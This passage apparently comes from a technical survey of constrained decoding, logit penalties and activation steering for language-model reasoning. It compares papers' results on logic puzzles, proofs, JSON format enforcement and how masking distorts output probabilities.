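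The second failure was poor planning. A model could keep making valid inferences without reaching the goal, because the mask doesn't favour "Fae is not herbivorous" over "Fae is a mammal".

Ma and Hu's chess experiments show that a constraint can guarantee valid steps without making them useful. They had nine open models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters play against the chess engine Stockfish at five levels of difficulty. Without a constraint, the models attempted an illegal move in 897 of 900 games, after about five moves on average. With a mask that allowed only legal moves, they lost 898 of 900 games and drew the other two. The models had to move without writing out their reasoning first, so they probably played below their best.

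The mask did much better on proofs. Ma and Hu asked the models to prove by resolution that three pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only two. None of the nine models succeeded without the mask, and all succeeded in all 50 attempts with it.

The mask may account for most of this result. Resolution can always derive a contradiction if one exists, and Ma and Hu's checker can forbid repeated statements. The standard encoding of this problem has six variables, so it allows at most 3⁶ = 729 different statements, excluding trivially true ones. A program that picked legal steps at random would eventually find the proof too, though perhaps not within the limit of 1,000 tokens. Comparing the model with such a program would show how much the model's choices matter.

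In the pigeonhole proof with four pigeons and three holes, the list of legal steps became too long to handle. Qwen2.5-7B completed the proof only after Ma and Hu restricted the list to the shortest statements.

### Moving the solver into training

Poesia and colleagues also used LogicGuide to produce training data. On yes-or-no puzzles, a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and training on such solutions teaches it little. One round of fine-tuning on all guided solutions with correct answers raised LLaMA's accuracy on new PrOntoQA puzzles from 72% to 80%. Fine-tuning only on solutions whose answers had a formal proof raised it to as much as 86%.

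Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, use a solver only during training. Their method, SPRING, rewards a step for being new as well as valid. A step is valid if it follows from the premises and the general rules of the puzzle. It is new if it is not a restated premise and does not already follow from the model's earlier deductions and those general rules. The training also penalises steps that contradict what came before. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, accuracy was up to 49.7 points higher than the original model's and up to 15.4 points higher than with training that rewarded only outcomes.

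Rewarding novelty discourages a model from repeating deductions, but it doesn't prevent detours. A detour such as "Fae is a mammal" would still count as both valid and new. The reward works better for puzzles like those in ZebraLogic, because they have a single solution and every new deduction rules out at least one remaining possibility.

### Checking a step after the model proposes it

A mask needs a list of every valid next step, but it is often easier to test a single claim. SymStep (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the model propose one complete claim at a time, such as "Alice's pet is the cat". A checker either accepts the claim or reports the contradiction it causes, and the model tries again if the claim is rejected. The method needs no access to the model's token probabilities.

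The checker keeps a table of the values still possible for each person. When it accepts that Alice has the cat, it removes the cat from everyone else's options. If that leaves Bob with only one possible pet, it assigns him that pet. The checker makes about 60% of the assignments automatically in this way.

SymStep's test is weaker than LogicGuide's. If the accepted claims allow Alice to have either the cat or the fish, SymStep's checker will accept the claim that she has the cat, even if the clues imply that she has the fish. LogicGuide would not list that claim, because it doesn't follow from the premises.

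A second version, SymStep+G, also gives a hint after each accepted claim. The hint lists the remaining options for the undecided item that has the fewest, such as "Blake's drink must be one of: Coffee, Juice". Usmanova and colleagues tested the parts separately on six puzzles, running Claude Haiku three times on each.

| Version | Puzzles solved in 18 attempts |
|---|---|
| One attempt with ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 0 |
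| Contradictions reported, no hints | 13 |
| Hints, no contradictions reported | 18 |
| Both | 18 |

The runs without hints failed because the model stalled, not because it contradicted its earlier claims. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that lack of direction is a bigger bottleneck than invalid deduction. This fits the planning failures in LogicGuide, but a hint provides both direction and the remaining options, which the checker has worked out for the model.

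Hints raised the number of ZebraLogic puzzles solved from 28 to 34 out of 35, but lowered the number of scheduling puzzles solved from 5 to 4 out of 6. Usmanova and colleagues suggest that the scheduling hints led the model away from solving the puzzles in a natural order.

The comparison with ordinary reasoning is less trustworthy. Direct answers and step-by-step reasoning both scored zero on the 35 ZebraLogic puzzles, even though 18 of them had only two houses. A two-house puzzle has 8 possible solutions with three attributes and 16 with four, so random guessing would fail on all 36 attempts at these puzzles (18 per method) only about 3% of the time. Usmanova and colleagues say their baseline scores for a larger model, Claude Sonnet, need to be re-evaluated with a corrected answer parser. A similar parsing problem may have affected the Haiku scores.

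### How masking distorts the model's choices

A mask checks whether a token can lead to an allowed output, but not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Suppose the next token is either A or B. The model gives A a probability of 0.9, but after A it would finish with an allowed output only 1% of the time. It gives B a probability of 0.1, and after B it would finish with an allowed output 90% of the time.

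Both tokens can lead to an allowed output, so the mask blocks neither, and the decoder still picks A 90% of the time. But if one let the model write freely and kept only the allowed outputs, most of them would start with B. Write c(v) for the chance of an allowed output after token v. The exact probability of v among allowed outputs is then

Q*(v) = P(v)c(v) / Σ P(u)c(u)

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
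| Probability from the model, P | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of an allowed output, c | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Probability with masking | 90% | 10% |
| Exact probability among allowed outputs | 9% | 91% |

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive this formula for constrained generation in general. Masking is equivalent to replacing every c above zero with 1. Ma and Hu's description of constrained decoding as leaving the relative probabilities of legal behaviour unchanged is true of the next token but not of the whole output.

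*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. When asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time. When masking enforced a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. Once the model had started with 0, it had to write 00000, however low a probability it assigned to that string.

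The same thing could happen in a proof. If a model starts an argument that it would normally continue with an invalid step, the mask blocks that step, and the model has to take a valid step that it assigned a low probability and that may not help complete the proof.

If an allowed output is defined as a complete proof of the goal, then c is the chance that the model will finish the proof. Masking doesn't make "Fae is a mammal" less likely, because the model can still complete the proof after that step. The exact formula would make the step less likely if the model often fails to finish the proof from there, so in principle it could help with planning failures that a mask can't prevent.

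### Restoring the right probabilities

The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and the decoder discards every output that breaks the rule. This gives exactly the right probabilities but can be very slow. In the A and B example, only 9.9% of outputs are allowed, so each allowed output takes about ten attempts. A long proof could take far more.

Grammar-aligned decoding estimates c from its own samples. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking, with c set to 1 for every token that isn't forbidden. After each sample, it goes back through the text and subtracts from c the probability the model gave to forbidden tokens. In their example, the model almost never stops after 00000, so the first time ASAp samples this string, its estimate of c for an opening 0 drops from 1 to about 4 in 10 billion. The next sample will then almost certainly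 start with 1. The estimates become exact only in the limit of many samples, and ASAp has to start over for each new prompt.

Sequential Monte Carlo instead develops several partial outputs, or particles, side by side. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three operations:

- **Extend:** add a token to each particle, using the mask.
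- **Reweight:** multiply the particle's weight by the total probability that the model gave to allowed tokens at that step.
- **Resample:** draw a new set of particles in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.

With ten particles in the A and B example, about nine will start with A and one with B. Suppose the next token decides whether the output is allowed. The nine A particles then get a weight of 0.01 each, or 0.09 in total, and the B particle gets 0.9. B's share of the weight is 0.9/0.99, or 91%, which is exactly right. But there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten particles starts with B, and then reweighting cannot recover B.

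For reasoning, the main advantage is that the weights can include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token. In one experiment, Loula and colleagues run a partial program on a test case after each line. The method could similarly use a proof checker to check each completed step, as SymStep does, while comparing several lines of argument.

Correcting the distortion helped only modestly in the experiments. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote database queries, accuracy was 53.1% without a constraint, 55.9% with a grammar mask and 59.7% with the corrected weights. Adding resampling and a check that each column belonged to the right table raised it to 62.0%. When the task was to write formal goals for a planning problem, the corrected weights alone made no significant difference. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses software from the same line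 of work.

A newer approach trains a small model to predict c in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and label every token by whether the complete output was grammatical. Their method, SHIM, learns to predict that label from the candidate token and the parser's current state, then adds the logarithm of its prediction to the token's logit. Averaged over several grammars, the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the exact one, a standard measure of how much they differ, was four to five times smaller than with masking.

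A similar method might work for proofs, with the proof state in place of the parser state, but it would probably be harder because a proof checker's state doesn't show what the model is trying to do. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) instead estimates c from a verifier's gradients, which extends the idea to properties that no grammar can describe.

Other remedies make different compromises. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to revise an output repeatedly, getting closer to the exact probabilities the longer it runs. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) accepts some distortion to reduce resampling. *GrammarRL* instead adapts the model to the mask.

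### Penalties instead of bans

Ordinary language has no checker that can list every valid next step. A soft constraint doesn't need one, because it only makes chosen tokens less likely. It subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the logit of every token v in a set S:

z′(v) = z(v) − λ

This multiplies the odds of picking a token from S by e^(−λ). With λ = 2, a 60% chance of writing "Wait" falls to 17%, but a 99% chance falls only to 93%. The model can therefore still write the word when its probability is very high, which a hard mask would prevent.

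A bonus instead makes chosen words more likely. An and colleagues choose the words to favour by comparing how often they appear in texts with and without the desired style. To avoid promoting words that make no sense in context, they apply the bonus only to tokens already among the model's top candidates.

Researchers have mainly used penalties on reasoning to discourage words of hesitation. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) studies models whose weights have been compressed to save memory, which makes them hesitate more. Penalising 50 markers such as "Wait", "But" and "perhaps" shortened their reasoning traces by 12–23% and maintained or improved accuracy. Accuracy fell when, as a control, the researchers penalised tokens that compression had barely affected, so the benefit depended on which words they penalised.

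*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports similar savings of about 1,000 tokens per response with little loss of accuracy. It also reports that inserting a single "wait" made the word up to 100 times more likely at later positions, which may help explain why one hesitation leads to another. With the penalty, failures from excessive reflection or cut-off answers fell from 86% to 37%. As with steering habits, part of the benefit may come from finishing in time rather than from better reasoning.

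NoWait, the method in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), penalizes certain tokens so heavily that it effectively bans them. It finds every token that contains one of 17 keywords. The researchers then remove false matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". Without this step, the ban would also cover "know" and "many", which contain the keywords "now" and "any".

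Penalising words such as "Wait" does not block any particular wrong step, and it can remove a chance to correct one. Tsui found that adding "Wait" after a planted error helps many models correct it. A fixed penalty makes the word less likely both after a mistake and after a correct answer that the model has already checked repeatedly.

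## Do constraints raise or lower reasoning accuracy?

Constraints lower accuracy when they cut a model's reasoning short and raise it when they keep finished reasoning from ending in an unreadable or impossible answer. Researchers have disagreed about the overall effect largely because their comparisons used different prompts and different rules for grading correct answers in the wrong format. Nearly all of their tests concern output layout or answer form, so they are weak evidence about constraints that check individual steps, such as the theorem prover in LogicGuide.

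### The dispute in 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with JSON, a format programs use to exchange labelled fields such as "reason" and "answer". One task was to join the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. Another was to choose a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases. The table shows percentage accuracy in free text and in JSON mode, a setting that makes a model produce JSON.

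| Model | Last letters, free | Last letters, JSON | GSM8K, free | GSM8K, JSON | Diagnosis, free | Diagnosis, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 1.8 | 76.6 | 29.9 | 44.1 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 0.7 | 89.3 | 47.8 | 41.6 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.1 | 7.6 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 22.6 |

JSON mode improved accuracy on diagnosis, where the model only had to pick from a list, but greatly reduced it on the two reasoning tasks. In the last-letter results, Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo had put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time, so its reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

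Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* in November 2024 on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. He objected that the free-text and JSON prompts differed. The JSON-mode prompt he examined included the instruction to "use the tool" but did not name a tool or mention JSON. Kurt wrote a prompt with the required layout and a worked example, then ran Llama-3-8B on the last-letter task with and without enforcing the layout. Enforcement raised accuracy from 73% to 77%. That is a gain of about six of 150 questions, which would be statistically significant only if no answers that were correct without enforcement became wrong with it.

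Kurt also showed how much the score depends on the program that extracts the answer. He graded one set of recorded free-text responses three ways. Measured accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku, and 61% with a looser set of patterns that accepted answers such as "e-S-S-E".

Tam and colleagues say parsing failures were not the main cause of the losses, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini had almost no such failures. But when the prompt asked Claude 3 Haiku for a particular JSON layout, its GSM8K score fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, and 60% of its responses could not be parsed.

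The 2024 losses are now mostly of historical interest. Tam and colleagues themselves found much smaller differences with GPT-4o-mini, using a newer OpenAI setting that enforces an exact layout. The model scored 91.7% on GSM8K with enforcement and 94.6% in free text. On last letters, it scored 86.1% with enforcement and 83.1% in free text. Both gaps were smaller than the variation between free-text prompts.

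### What a model loses without room to reason

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proved that some constraints limit what a model can compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence for each token. It can do longer computations by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. A grammar that allows only "yes" or "no" prevents this, because the model has to answer in one token.

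Such a model can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, those that circuits of fixed depth can compute. This class probably doesn't include the problem of deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. If it doesn't, no transformer can solve every case of that problem in a single token, however well trained, though a suitable one could solve it by writing out the steps.

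The proof applies only to grammars with a finite number of possible outputs, so it does not cover a JSON layout with an open-ended "reason" field. Banerjee and colleagues also proved that adding a reasoning section before the answer can restore the lost ability, but only for a specially constructed transformer, so the result is not guaranteed to hold for an ordinary trained model.

Their decoding method, also called CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker such as "<<". The decoder then enforces a grammar until the closing marker, after which the model writes freely again. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, which replaces the numbers in school word problems with variables, so the model has to write a formula. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the nine models.

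| Model | No reasoning requested, free | Answer only, constrained | Reasoning, free | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

The first two columns suggest that masking itself did little harm. When the free version was not asked to reason, the constrained version beat it on seven of the nine models, tied on one and lost on one by a single point. The constrained version usually fell behind only when the free version was told to reason.

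CRANE beat free reasoning by 2 to 10 points, partly because more of its formulas were well formed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of well-formed formulas rose from 82% to 94%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed at 95%, so the 3-point gain must have another source. However, the scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that the test had 100 problems and the gain was only three problems.

A more informative test used FOLIO, where models had to translate 203 logic problems into formal notation for a theorem prover. The grammar already left room for reasoning in comments. Llama-3.1-8B got 32.0% right in free text, 39.4% with the grammar enforced throughout and 46.3% with CRANE. About 86% of the translations were well formed under both constrained methods, so CRANE's 14 additional correct answers over full enforcement came from more accurate translations.

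### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Asking for a format in the prompt can change how a model reasons, and the mask can change which tokens it picks. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two effects in *The Format Tax* by running the same prompt with and without a mask and comparing both with free text. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, with outputs in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

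For the six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points. The table shows the results for each model. Its values are averages over several versions of the prompt, so they don't match those two figures exactly.

| Model | Free text (%) | Change when asked | Change when asked and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
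| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Asking for a structured format seems to lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. Structured responses were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of comparisons, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction. But the researchers sampled only one response per question at a temperature of 1, so some answers would have changed on a second try even without a format.

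The three newer closed models lost no accuracy on average when asked to answer in a given format. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether developers trained the models for this or whether it resulted from their general ability.

GPT-5.4-nano is the exception under enforcement. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points when the decoder enforced XML, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It did about as well under enforced JSON as in free text. Lee and colleagues suspect that its structured-output training focused on JSON.

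### A proof that masking the answer does no harm

The case for constraints is strongest when the mask begins after the reasoning has ended. *Constrained Decoding* proves that such a mask can't lower accuracy if it allows the correct answer and if the masked and unmasked versions continue from the same reasoning trace.

Let R be the trace and s(1) to s(T) the tokens of the correct answer. Without a mask, the chance of writing that answer is

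P(correct | R) = P(s(1)) × P(s(2)) × … × P(s(T))

where each probability depends on the prompt, the trace and the answer's earlier tokens. At each position, masking divides the correct token's probability by Z(t), the total probability of all the tokens that the mask allows there. The chance therefore becomes

P(correct | R) / (Z(1) × Z(2) × … × Z(T))

Each Z(t) is at most 1, so dividing by it can't lower the probability of the correct answer. That probability rises if the model assigned some probability to a token the mask forbids at any point in the correct answer.

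One of the paper's examples shows where such a gain comes from. Asked to join the last letters of Camilo, Becky, Eliza and Rebecca, a model correctly listed o, y, a and a, but answered "oya". Suppose that after "oya" it had a 60% chance of ending the answer, 30% of adding an "a" and 10% of adding another letter. A four-letter rule prevents it from ending there, so the allowed options have a total probability Z of 0.4, and the chance of adding the correct "a" rises from 30% to 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

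The proof holds despite the distortion caused by masking, because every allowed answer still becomes at least as likely as before. The distortion affects only how masking divides the forbidden answers' probability among the allowed ones.

Even simple rules can break the assumption that the mask allows the correct answer. A rule that requires a whole number prevents the model from answering 2.5. Models also often wrap JSON in code-block markers. If the grader accepts these markers but the mask forbids them, the mask can block a response that would have counted as correct.

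### Why the proof stops at the answer

When a mask applies during the reasoning, the model may write a different trace. Its accuracy is an average over all the traces it could write:

accuracy = Σ P(R) × P(correct | R)

The proof deals only with P(correct | R). A mask on the reasoning also changes P(R), which lowers accuracy if the forbidden traces lead to correct answers more often than the allowed ones. A mask on the answer may not make up for that loss.

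Suppose a model writes a detailed trace 90% of the time and a terse one the other 10%. It answers correctly after 80% of the detailed traces and 40% of the terse ones, so its overall accuracy is 76%. If a layout rule forbids detailed traces and a mask on the answer raises accuracy after terse ones to 50%, overall accuracy still falls by 26 points.

*Constrained Decoding* acknowledges that any realistic constraint could raise or lower reasoning accuracy. This includes requiring JSON with a "reason" field, because the mask is active while the model reasons.

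The same algebra gives a weaker guarantee when applied to the whole response, including the reasoning. Masking never lowers the probability of an allowed response, so correct responses in the required format can't become less likely. But the model might also have reached correct answers in responses that the mask forbids. Losing those responses can lower the score only if the grader would have accepted them.

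### What validity constraints improve

*Constrained Decoding* used eleven open models, one of them only to extract answers. For each layout, the researchers kept the prompt the same and added masks. A format mask enforced JSON but allowed any text as the answer. A validity mask also restricted the answer, for example to exactly four letters on the last-letter task. The table shows percentage accuracy on that task.

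| Model | Layout | No mask | Format mask | Format and validity masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Free reasoning, then JSON | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Free reasoning, then JSON | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Free reasoning, then JSON | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Free reasoning, then JSON | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Everything in JSON | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
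| Gemma-2-9B | Everything in JSON | 0.0 | 35.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Everything in JSON | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Everything in JSON | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.3 |

The largest gain from a validity mask was 17.4 points, for Llama-3-8B with free reasoning. None of it came from better reasoning, since the mask started only after the reasoning ended. In some cases the mask turned "H E N E" into "hene", which Kurt's looser patterns would also have accepted. In others it corrected real errors that a better parser wouldn't fix. For example, it supplied the missing letter in "oya", which made the answer match the trace.

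Most of the large gains from the format mask come from making responses parseable. The grader gave no credit for JSON that was inside code markers or followed a passage of free text. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86.7% with both masks, but the grader could parse only 0.2% of its unmasked responses.

The layout still affects accuracy when both masks are on. Llama-3-8B scored 71.0% when it reasoned freely first and 2.0% when it had to put everything in JSON. On GSM8K, none of the nine models tested scored lower when reasoning freely first, and some gained up to 12 points. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that the requested format itself lowers accuracy.

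The researchers constrained the reasoning by forcing each response to begin with "Let's think step by step", with mixed results. On GSM8K, this changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On the AIME 2026 competition, three models gained 1 to 2 points, but Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. They conclude that such a constraint helps only if the path it imposes is a good one, which is hard to know in advance. A fixed opening phrase can't block a wrong step, so the test has little bearing on methods like LogicGuide.

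### Wrong answers in valid form

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 1,000 simple questions twice, once with a prompt that asked for JSON and once with a mask that allowed only an answer field. The mask raised the share of valid responses from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of all responses that were valid and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A program can reject malformed JSON and try again, but it will act on a wrong answer in valid form.

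The mask's effect on accuracy depended on how Ray graded the answers. When a correct value in a malformed response counted, the mask lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. When only valid responses counted, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. On two-step arithmetic, the mask lowered accuracy from 32.2% to 5.3% under the first grading method but raised it from 3.3% to 5.3% under the second. One plausible reason for the large drops under the first method is that the models had been writing out their working in a form that broke the required layout, and the mask left no room for that working.

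In one of Ray's tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to fill in a calendar entry. The mask lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%, even though all responses were valid with and without it. Of the 104 failures under the mask, 102 had only the meeting's duration wrong. For example, one request for a 30-minute meeting produced a 180-minute entry.

Masking alone can't explain this result. If the mask had allowed every entry the model wrote without it, the correct entries could not have become rarer. Either the mask was stricter than Ray's validity check, perhaps about spacing or the order of the fields, or something else differed between the two runs. The errors were also concentrated in a single field, which looks more like a specific fault than a general loss of ability. Ray stresses that the software matters and found that one model's accuracy on the simple questions changed with the program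 that enforced the constraint.

### Why the papers disagree about enforcement

A mask usually appears to lower accuracy when the grader accepts correct answers in the wrong format, and to raise it when the grader rejects them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from enforcing a format. It excludes the validity masks.

| Test | Where the mask acts | Does a correct answer in the wrong format count? | Effect of enforcement |
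|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, six open models | Whole response | Yes | −1.6 |
| Ray, simple questions | Answer only | Yes | −8.7 |
| Ray, simple questions | Answer only | No | −1.0 |
| *Constrained Decoding*, last letters | Answer only | No | 0 to +12.9 |
| *Constrained Decoding*, last letters | Whole response | No | 0 to +63.6 |

Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning separately from formatting, so their test gave no credit for making responses easier to parse. Enforcing the format with a mask raised the share of responses in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy went from 57.3% to 55.7%. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be in a valid format, marking invalid responses as wrong would have given an accuracy of about 32% without the mask and 51% with it, a gain of 19 points.

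The study's more lenient grading is the better measure of reasoning. When a language model replaced an automatic answer extractor as the grader on the mathematics problems, the measured drop in accuracy under structured output shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6. About a third of the apparent loss in reasoning had occurred because the extractor failed to recognize correct answers.

Grading may not explain every disagreement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for GPT-OSS-20B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, though the GPT-OSS-20B figure is noisy. Lee and colleagues found the reverse. An earlier score for Qwen was implausibly low because its thinking had been cut off. The differences between models are so large that a result for one does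 not reliably predict the result for another.

### Reasoning first and constraining afterwards

Most of these papers propose the same remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and enforce the format only on the answer. Lee and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, the model answered in free text and then reformatted its answer in a second turn. This significantly improved accuracy over the one-turn format in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. In the other, the model used its separate thinking phase before writing the structured response, which helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11.

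The two-turn method also sometimes beat free text, for example by 8 points for Olmo 3.1 32B on the science questions. Since its first turn is ordinary free text, the gain must come from the second turn, where the model revised some answers or stated them in a way that was easier to extract.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the model writes an unconstrained draft and then a constrained answer based on it. With the draft in its context, the model assigns more probability to valid tokens, so the mask changes the distribution less. On GSM8K, the share of answers that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 49.4% to 73.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a smaller test by Ray, formatting the answer after the reasoning gave 40.7% accuracy, compared with 26.8% for a mask that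 allowed only an answer.

The decoder can also make the switch within a single response. *Thinking Before Constraining* uses a trigger token to start the constraint. A trigger that appears too early interrupts the reasoning. The experiments in *Constrained Decoding* used the model's end-of-response token as the trigger, so the decoder began the JSON answer only when the model would otherwise have stopped.

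A constraint that starts only after the reasoning phase can't prevent a wrong reasoning step, and it may never start at all. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) notes that a model which uses up its tokens while still reasoning leaves an empty answer. If a model skips the reasoning phase, the whole answer would be unconstrained. The remedy for such models is to restrict the first token to either the marker that opens the reasoning or the start of a valid answer.

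## What do these interventions cost in fluency, speed and other abilities?

Steering at the wrong strength can make a model lose more than half of its correct answers. Even steering that leaves the text fluent usually changes other behaviours and, on some inputs, shifts the model's behaviour the wrong way. Steering adds very little arithmetic, but the software that applies it slowed generation by 4–34% in one benchmark. Constrained decoding slows generation mainly because the software has to work out which tokens to forbid, and the measured loss of throughput from this step ranges from almost nothing to about 15%.

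### Too much strength ruins accuracy

In the MAGS experiments, Li and colleagues also varied the settings of the two fixed methods they used for comparison. The table shows the percentage accuracy of inference-time intervention on MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 47.8% without steering.

| Heads steered | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 29.8 |
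| 48 | 48.8 | 47.2 | 21.4 |
| 96 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 31.4 |

The best setting gained 2 points and the worst lost 26. Angular steering was just as sensitive to its rotation angle, scoring 48.8% at 0°, 50.6% at 30°, 20.6% at 120° and 50.0% at 300°. If 0° means no rotation, something other than steering produced the gain at 0°, which was half as large as the best gain in the table.

MAGS stayed between 49.2% and 53.0%, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But they tested it only on one or three heads and at strengths up to 1, where it removes all of a head's deviation inside the error subspace. At strengths of 0.5 and 1, inference-time intervention varied by only 2.6 points, less than MAGS did. The clearer advantage of a projection is that its strength has a natural maximum, whereas a fixed vector can be any length.

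One reason long vectors do damage is that most transformers rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer reads it. Suppose the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation and α times as long. After rescaling, everything the activation contained before steering shrinks by a factor of

1 / √(1 + α²)

The original activation keeps 89% of its size at α = 0.5, 71% at α = 1 and only 20% at α = 5. At α = 5, later layers therefore receive mostly the steering vector and little information about the problem.

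### Why perplexity is a weak test of fluency

Li and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(token))

where each probability depends on the text before the token. A perplexity of 1.23 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1/1.23, or 81%. Lower values count as more fluent. The table also includes contrastive decoding, which picks tokens by comparing the probabilities from a large and a small model.

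| Model | Test | No steering | Inference-time intervention | Angular steering | Contrastive decoding | MAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 1.229 | 1.227 | 1.232 | 1.295 | 1.227 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.196 | 1.335 | 1.335 | 1.271 | 1.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval | 1.121 | 1.136 | 1.131 | 1.152 | 1.130 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | 2.978 | 2.250 | 2.214 | 2.291 | 2.970 |
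| Gemma-4-E4B | MATH-500 | 1.107 | 1.121 | 1.279 | 1.130 | 1.108 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | GSM8K | 1.710 | 1.293 | 1.416 | 1.107 | 1.210 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | HumanEval | 1.231 | 1.267 | 1.334 | 1.272 | 1.281 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | MBPP | 5.169 | 5.053 | 5.475 | 4.748 | 5.059 |

MAGS kept perplexity within 0.01 of the unsteered model's on all four Llama tests. The two fixed methods raised perplexity in 10 of 16 comparisons, which fits the view that they disturb the text more than MAGS does.

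Lower perplexity often doesn't come with higher accuracy. For Llama on MBPP, both fixed methods lowered perplexity by about a quarter but also lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 1.6 points. For Gemma on GSM8K, contrastive decoding had the lowest perplexity and the lowest accuracy.

Bad text can get a good perplexity score if it is repetitive. If a model writes 100 sensible tokens at a perplexity of 1.23 and then gets stuck in a loop for 900 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, the perplexity of the whole text is 1.03, better than any value in the table. A single wrong step also has little effect on perplexity. If one token in a 200-token solution is a wrong number that the model gave a probability of 30%, that token raises the perplexity by only 0.6%.

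On HumanEval, inference-time intervention raised Gemma's perplexity only from 1.231 to 1.267, but accuracy fell from 56.0% to 46.3%, a net loss of 16 correct programs out of 164. That loss would be significant in a paired test unless more than about 65 programs switched between passing and failing. Li and colleagues suggest that constant steering disrupts the syntax of code, where one misplaced token can break a program.

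### Fluent text can still hide side effects

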